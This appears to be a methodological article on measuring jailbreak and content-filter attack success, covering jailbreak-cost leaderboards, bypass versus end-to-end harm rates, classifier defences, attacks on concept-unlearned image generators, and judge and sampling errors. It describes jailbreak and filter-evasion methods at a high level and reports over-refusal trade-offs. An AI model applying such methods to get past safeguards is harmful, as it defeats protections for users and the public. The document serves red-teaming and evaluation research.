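Anthropic calls its 200-attempt test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they're targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. It also notes that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that reads it faces one attempt, so a one-shot success rate of 0.1% would mean about one compromised agent on average. The any-of-1,000 rate would give only the chance of compromising at least one agent.

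A test that gives the attacker many attempts may still report the success rate of individual attempts rather than an any-of-k rate. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the published ASR was the share of individual attacks that worked.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it is reusable and works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybercrime. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 random combinations from 67 known jailbreak techniques. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tested the promising ones on 24 and finally on all 72.

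The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their cost appears as more than $14,000.

Reporting an attack's cost avoids some of the problems with any-of-k rates. There is no k to choose, failed attempts raise the cost, and the measure has no upper limit of 100%. If the question is what an attacker has to pay, there is also no need to subtract a baseline, because a plain prompt that works is the cheapest attack. Timm and colleagues did check the plain requests, sending each one ten times and counting it as answered if any of the ten outputs passed the judge.

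The dollar amount still depends on what the attacker is assumed to do. For cybercrime on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24, the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to confirm that it is reliable, the technical report estimates $206 if the attacker first screens candidates on a few requests, and $954 without screening. The models rank in the same order under all three estimates.

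The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random candidates include no universal jailbreak, the true share is probably below 3 in 1,000, and the bound is the average cost of finding one at that rate. A lucky attacker could pay much less. Testing 10,000 candidates without success would raise the bound about tenfold, even though the models were no safer. The figure also can't be used to distinguish Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

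A cost measure still has the problems of prompts, judges and thresholds. FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the jailbroken answers in a sample labelled by people, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If those rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% score needed to qualify. In biology, the judge missed a third of the jailbroken answers, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%.

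Biology is also the one domain where the search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The judge's missed answers can't fully explain this, because by the same arithmetic no jailbreak could qualify for explosives either, and the search found some there. The judge probably misses fewer answers when a jailbreak is strong. Still, the judge may be part of the reason biology appears so hard to jailbreak, along with the models' safeguards.

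The attacker's skill matters even more. Timm and colleagues had an experienced tester put together 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini with random search, but only 1.7 times as many with the expert. All of these attacks were fixed in advance. The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

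## Content filters: blocked prompts and harmful outputs

An attack on a model behind a content filter must get past the filter and make the model produce something harmful. The block rate is the share of attacks that the filter stops, and the bypass rate is the share that gets past it. If the filter checks both inputs and outputs, an attack must pass both checks to count as a bypass. The end-to-end harm rate is the share of attacks that deliver a harmful output to the user, so it equals D1 when the filter is the defence. *SelfGrader* (2026), which tests a jailbreak detector, reports the bypass rate as a "pass guardrail rate" and the end-to-end harm rate as the attack success rate.

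The two are linked by a simple identity:

end-to-end harm = P(passes the filter) × P(harmful output, given that it passes).

If 60% of attacks get past the filter and 10% of those produce something harmful, the end-to-end harm rate is 6%. For the same test, one paper could report that attackers beat the filter 60% of the time and another that they succeed 6% of the time.

The invented counts below are for 200 attacks, 40 of which work on the model without the filter.

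| | Harmful without the filter | Harmless without the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Filter passes | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Multiplying the 60% bypass rate by the 20% unfiltered attack success rate gives 12%, twice the true figure of 6%, because it assumes that the filter blocks working and failing attacks equally often. Here the filter blocks 70% of the attacks that work and only 33% of the others. With the same 60% bypass rate, the filtered success rate could range from 0%, if the filter blocked all 40 working attacks, to 20%, if it blocked only failing ones.

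### Blocking attacks that would have failed

Real filters can block attacks without preventing much harm. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that run on encrypted prompts, in front of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Without a filter, 11.0% of attacks produced harm. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, blocked 61.3% of attacks but lowered the harm rate only to 7.1%, a 35% reduction. JBShield, which uses the model's internal state to detect attacks, blocked 23.0% but left the harm rate at 11.0%, so practically all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

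*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports block rates and graded harm separately for 100 harmful requests to Vicuna 7B. In the table, the likelihood filter blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability, the probes are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, and the guard model is a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier. The suffix attack adds the same string to every request, while the fluent attack searches for a natural-sounding prompt for each one.

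| Safeguard | Attack | Block rate | Harm without safeguard | Harm with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | None | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | None | 21% | 7% | 3% |
| Middle-layer probe | None | 89% | 7% | 3% |
| Likelihood filter | Suffix | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Likelihood filter | Fluent | 0% | 74% | 72% |
| Guard model | Fluent | 96% | 74% | 3% |

The likelihood filter lets every plain prompt through (a 100% bypass rate), but the harm rate is only 7% because Vicuna handles most of the requests safely by itself. The middle-layer probe blocks about four times as many plain prompts as the early-layer probe, but the same amount of harm remains. Someone comparing only block rates would choose the middle-layer probe, even though it is no safer on these prompts.

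An attack can also get past a filter and then fail because its disguise confuses the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with two attacks that hide text from filters. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without a disguise, 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under the other. Hong and colleagues found that models they ran locally gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the attacked version in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for models they reached through a company's servers. The harm rate among attacks that pass the filter may therefore be low because the model can't follow the prompt, and a more capable model behind the same filter could be less safe.

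### Which attacks to count

The denominator matters as much for filters as for refusals. Suppose the filter in the invented example blocks 150 of the 200 requests when they are sent as plain prompts. The attack gets 80 of those 150 past the filter, and five of the 80 produce harmful outputs.

| Attacks counted | Get past the filter | Get past and produce harm |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 120 (60%) | 12 (6%) |
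| The 40 that work on the unfiltered model | 12 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| The 150 whose plain prompt the filter blocks | 80 (53%) | 5 (3%) |

The harm rate across all attacks measures how often this attacker gets a harmful output from the whole system. It doesn't measure how good the filter is, because a tester can lower the rate by adding attacks that never work.

Counting only attacks that succeed on the unfiltered model measures the filter's contribution. If 20% of attacks succeed without the filter and 30% of those still succeed with it, the overall success rate is 6%. The 30% figure alone doesn't show how often attacks succeed without the filter. Attacks taken from an earlier test without a filter also weren't designed to evade one.

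Counting only the requests that the filter initially blocked shows whether an attack can get them past it, but, as with refusals, this method favours a weak filter. Here it excludes 50 requests, which account for seven of the 12 harmful outputs.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts all attacks in its main tables. Xin and colleagues ran ten jailbreak attacks, based on 417 harmful prompts, against seven models and six filters. Five of the filters check inputs and outputs, while GradSafe checks only inputs. They conclude that filters currently have the advantage over attacks, because overall pass rates are mostly under 5%, while attack papers report success rates above 90%.

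The 5% figure applies to only two of the six filters, PromptGuard and OpenAI's o3. The team prompted o3, a general model, to act as a filter. Pass rates averaged over all six filters are mostly between 15% and 35%. PromptGuard also blocks every benign prompt in the study, so its low pass rate doesn't show whether it can recognise an attack.

The comparison with 90% is also between a bypass rate and a harm rate. The tables give the unfiltered ASR and the pass rate, but not the share of attacks that both pass the filter and produce harm. That share is at most the smaller of the two rates and at least their sum minus 100%. The last column below shows the range these limits allow.

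| Attack, model and filter | ASR without filter | Pass rate | Possible end-to-end harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B, GradSafe | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| DrAttack, Mistral 7B, Llama Guard | 67% | 26% | 0% to 26% |
| TAP, Mistral 7B, Llama Guard | 98% | 8% | 6% to 8% |
| ReNeLLM, Vicuna 7B, GradSafe | 85% | 99% | 84% to 85% |

GradSafe lets through most DeepInception and ReNeLLM prompts, but DeepInception produces almost no harmful output, while ReNeLLM nearly always succeeds. Some of the published pass rates are also impossible. For GPT-4o, PromptGuard catches 99% of PAIR prompts at the input stage, so at most 1% can pass, but the table lists a pass rate of 29%.

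Xin and colleagues plot detection rates for successful jailbreaks alone, but only for Mistral 7B. For TAP, counting only successful attacks makes little difference, because almost every attempt works on that model. Llama Guard lets through 8% of all TAP attacks, which means it lets through between 6% and 8% of the successful ones. For DrAttack, it lets through 26% of all attacks, but the share of successful attacks it lets through could be anywhere from 0% to 39%.

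The pass rate's denominator probably matters more for models that resist most attacks. Xin and colleagues note that when attacks succeed on the two Llama models, the prompts and answers tend to be stealthier and to pass the filters more often. Most attacks on those models fail, so a pass rate over all attacks is likely to make the filters look better than they are against the attacks that succeed.

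### Two selected test sets

How prompts are selected can also determine a filter's bypass rate before the test begins. In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) collected prompts for Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. They checked the I2P prompts against a list of about 800 words banned by the image service Midjourney. The list would have blocked 34% of them. They kept the prompts that the list missed and that were at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate image, which left about 1,100.

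The word list has a bypass rate of 100% on this set because Brack and colleagues removed every prompt that it caught. On all of I2P, its bypass rate is 66%. The selected set can't show how often the word list fails, but it is a good source of examples that a better filter should catch. For instance, the team found that the list banned "blood" but not "bleeding".

The published counts give a rough lower limit on the end-to-end harm rate for the full list. The 1,100 prompts are about 23% of I2P, and each is at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate image, so the rate would be at least about 12%. But the likelihoods come from Stable Diffusion and the word list from Midjourney, so the estimate describes a filter and generator that neither service necessarily ran together.

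Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, selected unsafe examples by judging the videos themselves. They generated 5,607 videos from prompts meant to produce unsafe content, removed duplicates and poor-quality results, and had 403 people rate the remaining 2,112. Based on the ratings, they classed 937 as unsafe. They tested their detector on a sample of these and an equal number of harmless videos.

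This is a sensible way to measure a detector's mistakes, but the end-to-end harm rate also depends on how many prompts produce unsafe videos. If every prompt produces one and the detector misses 6% of them, 6% of prompts end in harm. If only 44% of prompts produce one, as with the 937 out of 2,112, the same miss rate gives a harm rate of 2.6%.

### An attacker who knows about the filter

Most of the attacks that Xin and colleagues tested were designed to defeat a model with no filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed let their fluent attack use information about each safeguard to search for prompts that would get past it. They ran the search three times on each of the 100 requests.

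The attack succeeded in 74% of attempts on the undefended model, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 79%. The guard model cut this to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards left the success rate between 72% and 75%, within the undefended model's confidence interval. The sixth, which runs the model on several scrambled copies of a prompt and takes a vote, lowered it to 65%.

The comparison slightly understates the safeguards' effect, because each search against a defended model continued from prompts found in the undefended search. This extra search may be why one safeguard, a system prompt that encourages refusal, had a success rate of 75%, one percentage point above the undefended model. The advantage is too small to explain the other results, because the attack had nearly reached its limit on the undefended model.

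The guard's 3% also depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried another attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, with about one thirtieth of the search budget. It succeeded against the guard 19% of the time. A filter's harm rate can therefore be higher under another attack than under the one that works best on the bare model.

### When the grader declines to answer

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade the outputs, and it refused to score 240 of the 8,003 responses. These refusals came from the grader, not the model under test. The ungraded responses were about as long as the graded ones, and a grader from another developer judged 167 of the 240 harmful.

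When a score is missing, a program that looks for a harmful verdict may record the attack as a failure. Under the fluent attack, this would have lowered measured success by seven to nine percentage points for each defence other than the guard. The undefended rate would have been 66% instead of 74%. The guard's rate would have stayed at 3%, because it blocked almost everything before it reached the grader, so its measured benefit would have shrunk from 71 points to 63.

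Dropping the ungraded responses distorts the success rate less in this case. The undefended model had 28 ungraded responses in 300 attempts, and excluding them gives a success rate of about 73%. This is close to 74% only because the ungraded responses were not much more harmful than the rest. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead publish the other grader's score, along with the range between counting every missing score as a failure and counting every one as a success. For the undefended model, that range is 66% to 75%.

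Models used as filters can also refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked language models to screen biological sequences for hazards, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. The true positive rate changes by an order of magnitude depending on whether the tester excludes these refusals or counts them as hazard warnings. The right choice depends on what the deployed system does when its screener refuses. If the system blocks the request, the refused toxins count as caught and the refused harmless sequences are false alarms. If it lets the request through, the refused toxins are misses, so excluding the refusals misrepresents the system in both cases.

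### Fewer harmful outputs, more blocked users

Most filters calculate a score and block anything above a threshold. This threshold changes what users receive, while a judge's success threshold changes only the measurement. Lowering the filter's threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, and a filter can reach a harm rate of zero by blocking everything.

Pang and colleagues' detector shows the trade-off. It can check a video at 20 stages during generation, and the operator chooses what share of those checks must flag the video before the system blocks it. These are the results for the VideoCrafter generator.

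| Share of checks that must flag the video | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 44% |
| 60% | 6% | 13% |
| 100% | 34% | 0% |

Someone who reported only the missed videos could make the same detector look 17 times better by choosing 30% instead of 100%.

A filter's precision, like a judge's, depends on how common harmful content is. At the 60% setting, about 88% of the blocked videos in the balanced test are unsafe. If one video in 100 were unsafe, that share would fall to about 7%.

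To compare two filters fairly, a tester should set their thresholds so that they block the same share of benign requests, then compare the harm that remains. Xin and colleagues left the filters at fixed settings, but two of them, Llama Guard and InjecGuard, each happen to block 6% of the benign prompts. Llama Guard catches 96% of the plain harmful prompts and InjecGuard catches 47%, but the order can change under attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, Llama Guard lets through 20% of CodeChameleon attacks and InjecGuard lets through none, while Llama Guard lets through 9% of TAP attacks and InjecGuard lets through 54%. Matching the false alarm rates makes the comparison fair for each attack, but it doesn't show which filter is better overall.

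The benign requests have to match too, because the false-alarm rate depends on them. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions. On benign prompts that resembled the harmful ones in topic, the model alone refused 8%, and the system with the middle-layer probe refused 26%. The probe therefore blocked at least 18% of these prompts, compared with 1% of the general instructions.

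Adding filters can make the trade-off much worse. With the guard model alone, the harm rate was 3.0% and the system refused 26% of those benign prompts. With all seven safeguards, the harm rate was 2.3%, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, but the system refused 83% of the benign prompts. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

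### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both sides of the trade-off. The team trained filters on synthetic examples that language models generated from written rules about what to allow. One classifier checks the input, and another scores the output as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

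Sharma and colleagues report two undefended baselines that differ by a factor of six. For one test, they took a random 10% of the prompts that people had written while trying to break a prototype. For the other, they generated jailbreaks automatically and dropped every prompt that failed to elicit harmful output from a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse.

| | Prompts from human attackers | Generated and pre-selected prompts |
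|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model, no classifiers | 14% | 86% |
| With classifiers | 0.5% | under 5% |
| Share of harm prevented | 96% | over 94% |

The helpful-only model had a success rate of only 16% on the human attackers' prompts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attackers had changed the questions so much to evade the classifiers that the answers no longer contained the information originally requested. Most of these prompts were unlikely to succeed against any model, which helps keep the filtered rate down to 0.5%. If every prompt that got past the classifiers also worked on the helpful-only model, the classifiers let through about 3% of the working prompts, which is much closer than 0.5% to the result on the pre-selected set.

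The share of harm prevented is also similar in the two tests, as expected if prompt selection explains much of the gap between 0.5% and 5%. Prompt selection may not explain the whole gap, because the tests used different classifiers, subjects and success criteria. To count as a success, an output had to contain at least half as much relevant detail as the helpful-only model's answers in the test with human attackers' prompts, while covering a quarter of the topics could be enough in the test with generated prompts.

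The prototype behind the 0.5% figure would have been nearly unusable, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This prototype also produced the paper's best-known finding, that nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of attempts. Sharma and colleagues then retrained the classifiers and chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. The version with the under-5% harm rate increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Another retrained version, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%, did better than the prototype on the human attackers' prompts, but those attackers never had the chance to target it.

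In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems at much closer false-alarm rates. They set most of the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and also measured refusals on real traffic. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They report the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand queries by the human attackers, so the figure isn't comparable with an attack success rate.

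| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier, which judges each output together with its input, has a lower rate than the previous generation in both of the last two columns, so its lower vulnerability rate can't be the result of blocking more users. The production system is harder to compare with the two-stage cascade. It has fewer vulnerabilities but refuses more traffic, so part of its advantage could come from a stricter threshold.

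The counts are also too small to be good evidence that the production system is the hardest of the four to break. If it were as weak as the previous generation and each query had an equal, independent chance of exposing a vulnerability, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries. The figures are good evidence that all four systems are hard to break and place little burden on ordinary users.

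Stopping an answer partway through also makes it less clear what counts as blocked. In a separate test on about 7,000 saved exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the classifier flags the output at any point. As they acknowledge, this may understate attack success, because a user could already have read the harmful part by then. During the 2025 trial, a software fault let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. When a filter can stop an answer partway through, the tester should grade the text that reached the user before the cut-off, whether or not the classifier eventually flagged the output.

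## One published table under six scoring rules

Scoring the same images under a different rule can move a defence from last place to first. Zhang and colleagues' published results on Van Gogh's painting style are a good example, because they include rates with and without an attack at two success thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues tested four unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 50 prompts for pictures in Van Gogh's style. Each version uses a different unlearning method: ESD, FMN, UCE or AC ("ablating concepts"). They scored the pictures with a classifier that sorts images into 129 styles. A picture counts as a success under the top-1 rule if the classifier ranks Van Gogh first, and under the top-3 rule if Van Gogh is among its top three styles. They added the top-3 rule because top-1 seemed too strict when they looked at the pictures.

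The table gives the published results for UnlearnDiffAtk. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, using the difference and the share of remaining room defined earlier.

| | Plain (D0) | Attacked (D1) | Difference | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, top-1 | 2% | 32% | 30 points | 31% |
| FMN, top-1 | 10% | 56% | 46 points | 51% |
| AC, top-1 | 12% | 77% | 65 points | 74% |
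| UCE, top-1 | 62% | 94% | 32 points | 84% |
| ESD, top-3 | 16% | 76% | 60 points | 71% |
| FMN, top-3 | 32% | 90% | 58 points | 85% |
| AC, top-3 | 52% | 92% | 40 points | 83% |
| UCE, top-3 | 78% | 100% | 22 points | 100% |

Three measures at two thresholds make six scoring rules, which put the methods in four different orders.

| Safest method first | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under attack | ESD, FMN, AC, UCE | ESD, FMN, AC, UCE |
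| Difference | ESD, UCE, FMN, AC | UCE, AC, FMN, ESD |
| Share of room | ESD, FMN, AC, UCE | ESD, AC, FMN, UCE |

ESD is the safest method and UCE the least safe at both thresholds when ranked by success rate under attack. Ranking by the difference between the attacked and plain rates at top-3 exactly reverses the order. UCE comes first only because it had already failed on 39 of the 50 plain prompts, so the attack could add at most 11 failures, and it added all 11. ESD looked weak in the P4D results for a similar reason. Dividing the difference by the share of plain prompts on which the method had not already failed puts ESD first again, though AC and FMN swap places.

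At top-1, ESD also has the smallest difference, followed closely by UCE. The stricter rule favours ESD because, on 22 of the 50 prompts, the attack on ESD got Van Gogh into the classifier's top three but not into first place. With UCE, this happened on only three prompts.

### Which ranking to use

A developer who expects attacks should choose among these methods by the rate under attack, which measures how often this attacker ends up with a Van Gogh picture. The table has no row for the undefended model, but adding one couldn't change the order, because all four methods start from the same model.

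The missing rate appears in a later paper with several of the same authors, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports an undefended rate of 100% under the same attack. The rate in that test was 96% with UCE and 36% with ESD, so UCE lowered the rate by 4 percentage points and ESD by 64. Prompt selection may explain part of the 100%, since the earlier paper describes checking that ordinary Stable Diffusion could produce the unwanted content from its prompts.

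The difference is more useful to someone studying attacks. Against ESD at top-3, UnlearnDiffAtk adds 60 points and P4D adds 62. The comparison is fair because both attacks start from the same 16% baseline.

The share of room suits a developer who is repairing one method and wants to know how much of its protection survives an attack. For UCE at top-3, none of it survives, but the more urgent problem is that 78% of the plain prompts already work without an attack.

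The choice of threshold depends on what counts as imitation. Top-1 suits a developer worried about pictures that look more like Van Gogh's work than any other painter's, while top-3 also counts weaker resemblances. Neither measures resemblance directly, because Van Gogh's rank depends on which other painters are on the classifier's list. If the list included more painters with similar styles, he could drop from third place to fifth on the same picture.

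Later papers that use this kind of classifier apply different cut-offs. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses top-1 on the same 50 prompts, and *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* uses top-3. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) uses top-10 and cites the UnlearnDiffAtk paper as precedent, although that paper reports top-1 and top-3. *ActErase* (2026) reports top-1, top-3 and top-5 together because top-1 results differed little between methods.

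### Sampling error with 50 prompts

A rate measured on 50 prompts is only a rough guide to the rate on other prompts of the same kind. If p is the measured rate and n the number of prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For ESD's 76% at top-3, the Wilson interval is 63% to 86%. The familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%, which is why *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals. For UCE's 100%, the familiar formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that three methods erased Van Gogh completely, but zero successes on 50 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

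ESD's interval at top-3 overlaps with those of FMN (79% to 96%) and AC (81% to 97%). This overlap doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because separate intervals don't account for every method being tested on the same prompts. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the prompts on which two methods give different results.

Under attack, ESD held on 12 prompts and FMN on five. If FMN's five are all among ESD's 12, the methods differ on seven prompts, and ESD does better on all seven. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of those prompts, and the chance of either method winning all seven would be 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%. If the methods instead held on entirely different prompts, they would differ on 17, with ESD better on 12 and FMN on five. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 14% of the time (both percentages come from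 McNemar's exact test). The published totals fit both cases, so judging whether ESD's lead over FMN is more than luck would require the results for each prompt.

Pairing helps most when prompts vary widely in difficulty, as they often do. In tests on Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that the choice of harmful request explained 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. They also tested the safeguard that takes a vote over scrambled copies of a prompt. The attack succeeded only without the safeguard in 43 attempts and only with it in 15, for a p-value of 0.0003. An unpaired test would give about 0.01. Both values are probably too small, because the 300 attempts consist of three on each of 100 requests and aren't fully independent.

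The attack's results also vary from run to run. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated an attack on the undefended model, the outcomes of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, that implies that about 15 requests in 100 switch between success and failure with no change in the defence.

The Van Gogh rates also changed in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, but they differ from the earlier top-1 rates by only two to five points for all four methods, and the order is the same. In another test that appears in both papers, however, ESD's rate for drawing a tench rose from 36% to 48%. Subtracting the old baselines from the new Van Gogh rates gives a top-1 difference of 34 points for both ESD and UCE, which eliminates ESD's narrow lead.

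The swap between AC and FMN is just as fragile. One more success against AC would undo it, and under P4D the two methods don't swap.

### A rate that 50 prompts can't produce

AC's top-1 rate under attack appears in the paper as 77.00%. With 50 prompts, each success adds two percentage points, so 38 successes give 76% and 39 give 78%. A few missing images wouldn't explain the figure, because no denominator below 100 gives 77.00% to two decimal places. Averaging two runs could produce it, but the other 23 rates in the table are all even numbers, so a misprint is more likely.

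The 2024 paper reports 72% for AC, a rate that 50 prompts can produce. AC keeps its place in all three top-1 rankings whether the true figure is 72%, 76% or 78%. Readers can catch this kind of error only if a paper states how many trials it used for each rate.

The text has a similar slip in a passage about ESD, where the top-3 rate is given as above 80% but the table shows 76%. A separate experiment, which guided the attack with pictures from a newer version of Stable Diffusion, did reach 82%.

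### What a report should disclose

The Van Gogh table could be rescored because Zhang and colleagues published more detail than most readers would need. Other questions remain open because the necessary numbers are missing.

| A report should give | In the Van Gogh test |
|---|---|
| All four rates, U0 to D1 | D0 and D1, with U1 in a later paper |
| The filter rule, with counts before and after | A description of the check and a final count of 50 |
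| Results on a common prompt set | The same 50 prompts for every method |
| Fresh samples after selection | Original random seeds, so not fresh |
| Attempts per goal | Up to 40 optimisation steps for the attack |
| Results across thresholds | Top-1 and top-3 |
| Judge error in each condition | One classifier for all pictures, with no error rate for each method |
| The outcome for every prompt | Totals only |

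The undefended rates can change how a reader interprets the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts against seven safeguards. Two of the safeguards failed on exactly the same prompts as the undefended model because they had blocked nothing. Without the undefended model for comparison, their identical failures could look like a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in every comparison of this kind.

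Undefended rates also help compare a method's results across models. The 2024 paper's method, AdvUnlearn, had a Van Gogh rate of 2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *AEGIS* (2026) reports a rate of 48% for it on version 2.1. The undefended rate was 100% in both papers, so AdvUnlearn lowered the rate by 98 points on the older model and 52 on the newer one. Differences in how the two teams trained or attacked the model may explain part of the gap.

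The Van Gogh baseline may also be too low, if the attack had up to 40 tries at each prompt and the plain prompt had only one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the chat model Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 plain requests when asked each one once, but when asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to the paper's strictest judge. A person's informal reading put the share at 42%.

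That paper also shows why a single error rate for the judge isn't enough. Attacks that translate requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate with a keyword judge, the highest of eight attacks. When a language model scored the answers for usefulness, the same attacks had the lowest rate, 2.7%. A review of 50 answers from Vicuna found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it.

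Style classifiers can fail in the opposite direction. *D-Scope* (2026) tested a published classifier on pictures from two newer generators, and the classifier named the right style less than 10% of the time. Under that classifier, a model that had unlearned nothing would seem to have forgotten nearly every style. *D-Scope* trained a new classifier for each generator and kept only the ten styles (out of 50) that both classifiers recognised at least 80% of the time. It chose these styles before looking at any unlearning results, then measured recognition again on the unmodified models used in the main tests, where it was at least 90% for all ten. This is a good example of a filter with a stated rule and a fresh check, although the results cover only styles that are easy to recognise.

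Even with capable judges, the ranking of methods with close scores can depend on the judge. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) scored Van Gogh removal with three general-purpose models that can process images, and the exact order of the methods changed with the model used.

Besides allowing paired tests, outcomes for each prompt show how many prompts an attacker could break by trying more than one attack. Against ESD at top-3, P4D succeeded on 39 of the 50 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 38. An attacker who tries both could succeed on anywhere from 39 to all 50, depending on how much the two sets overlap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this kind of gap for jailbreaks and found that counting every prompt broken by at least one version of an attack gave rates 18 to 33 points higher than the best single version's.

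None of these disclosures can make up for a weak attack. AdvUnlearn's 2% on Van Gogh is one success in 50, with an interval from 0.4% to 10%. That interval accounts for chance variation in the prompts but not for the choice of attack. Another attack in the same paper, CCE, succeeded 28% of the time.

### Other recommendations

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose estimands worth comparing, check that complying with the prompts would be harmful, and report the judge's performance for each system and attack, with corrections where its errors differ.

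Only the last of these is on the list above. The first two concern decisions that disclosure can't replace. Even if a paper published all eight items, UCE's developer could still advertise the 22-point difference. Naming the main measure before the experiment would prevent that.

The prompts also have to be checked separately. Van Gogh died in 1890 and his paintings are out of copyright, so a picture in his style does little harm. No success rate can show whether the 50 prompts are a good substitute for requests to copy artists whose work is still protected.

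The list adds numbers that the four recommendations don't mention, such as filter counts and outcomes for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues do support detailed records elsewhere in their paper, warning that these problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without them. They had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* asks for more, including software versions, failed calls and outputs that the judge couldn't interpret. It also recommends a final judge that played no part in the attack, because a search can reach high scores without producing anything useful. Its own study doesn't meet this standard, as it acknowledges, because the model that scored the answers also wrote the prompts for an attack called PAP. That model scored PAP as successful on all 50 requests against Vicuna, while a separate classifier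 counted nine successes. The two judges also define harm differently, so the model's dual role may not be the cause of the gap.

### Cost and hazards

Some of these disclosures require a lot of computation. UnlearnDiffAtk needed about 39 minutes per Van Gogh prompt on one GPU, so testing one method on 50 prompts takes about 32 hours. Testing the four methods and the undefended model would take almost a week, and five complete runs would take more than a month. Halving the sampling error would require about four times as many prompts.

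But this objection doesn't apply to most of the list. Filter counts, a second threshold and the outcome for each prompt come from data the tester already has, and plain prompts need no optimisation. A tester with a small budget can publish all of that and save repeated runs for methods whose results are close. Checking the judge is harder on a small budget because it takes people's time and can expose them to disturbing material.

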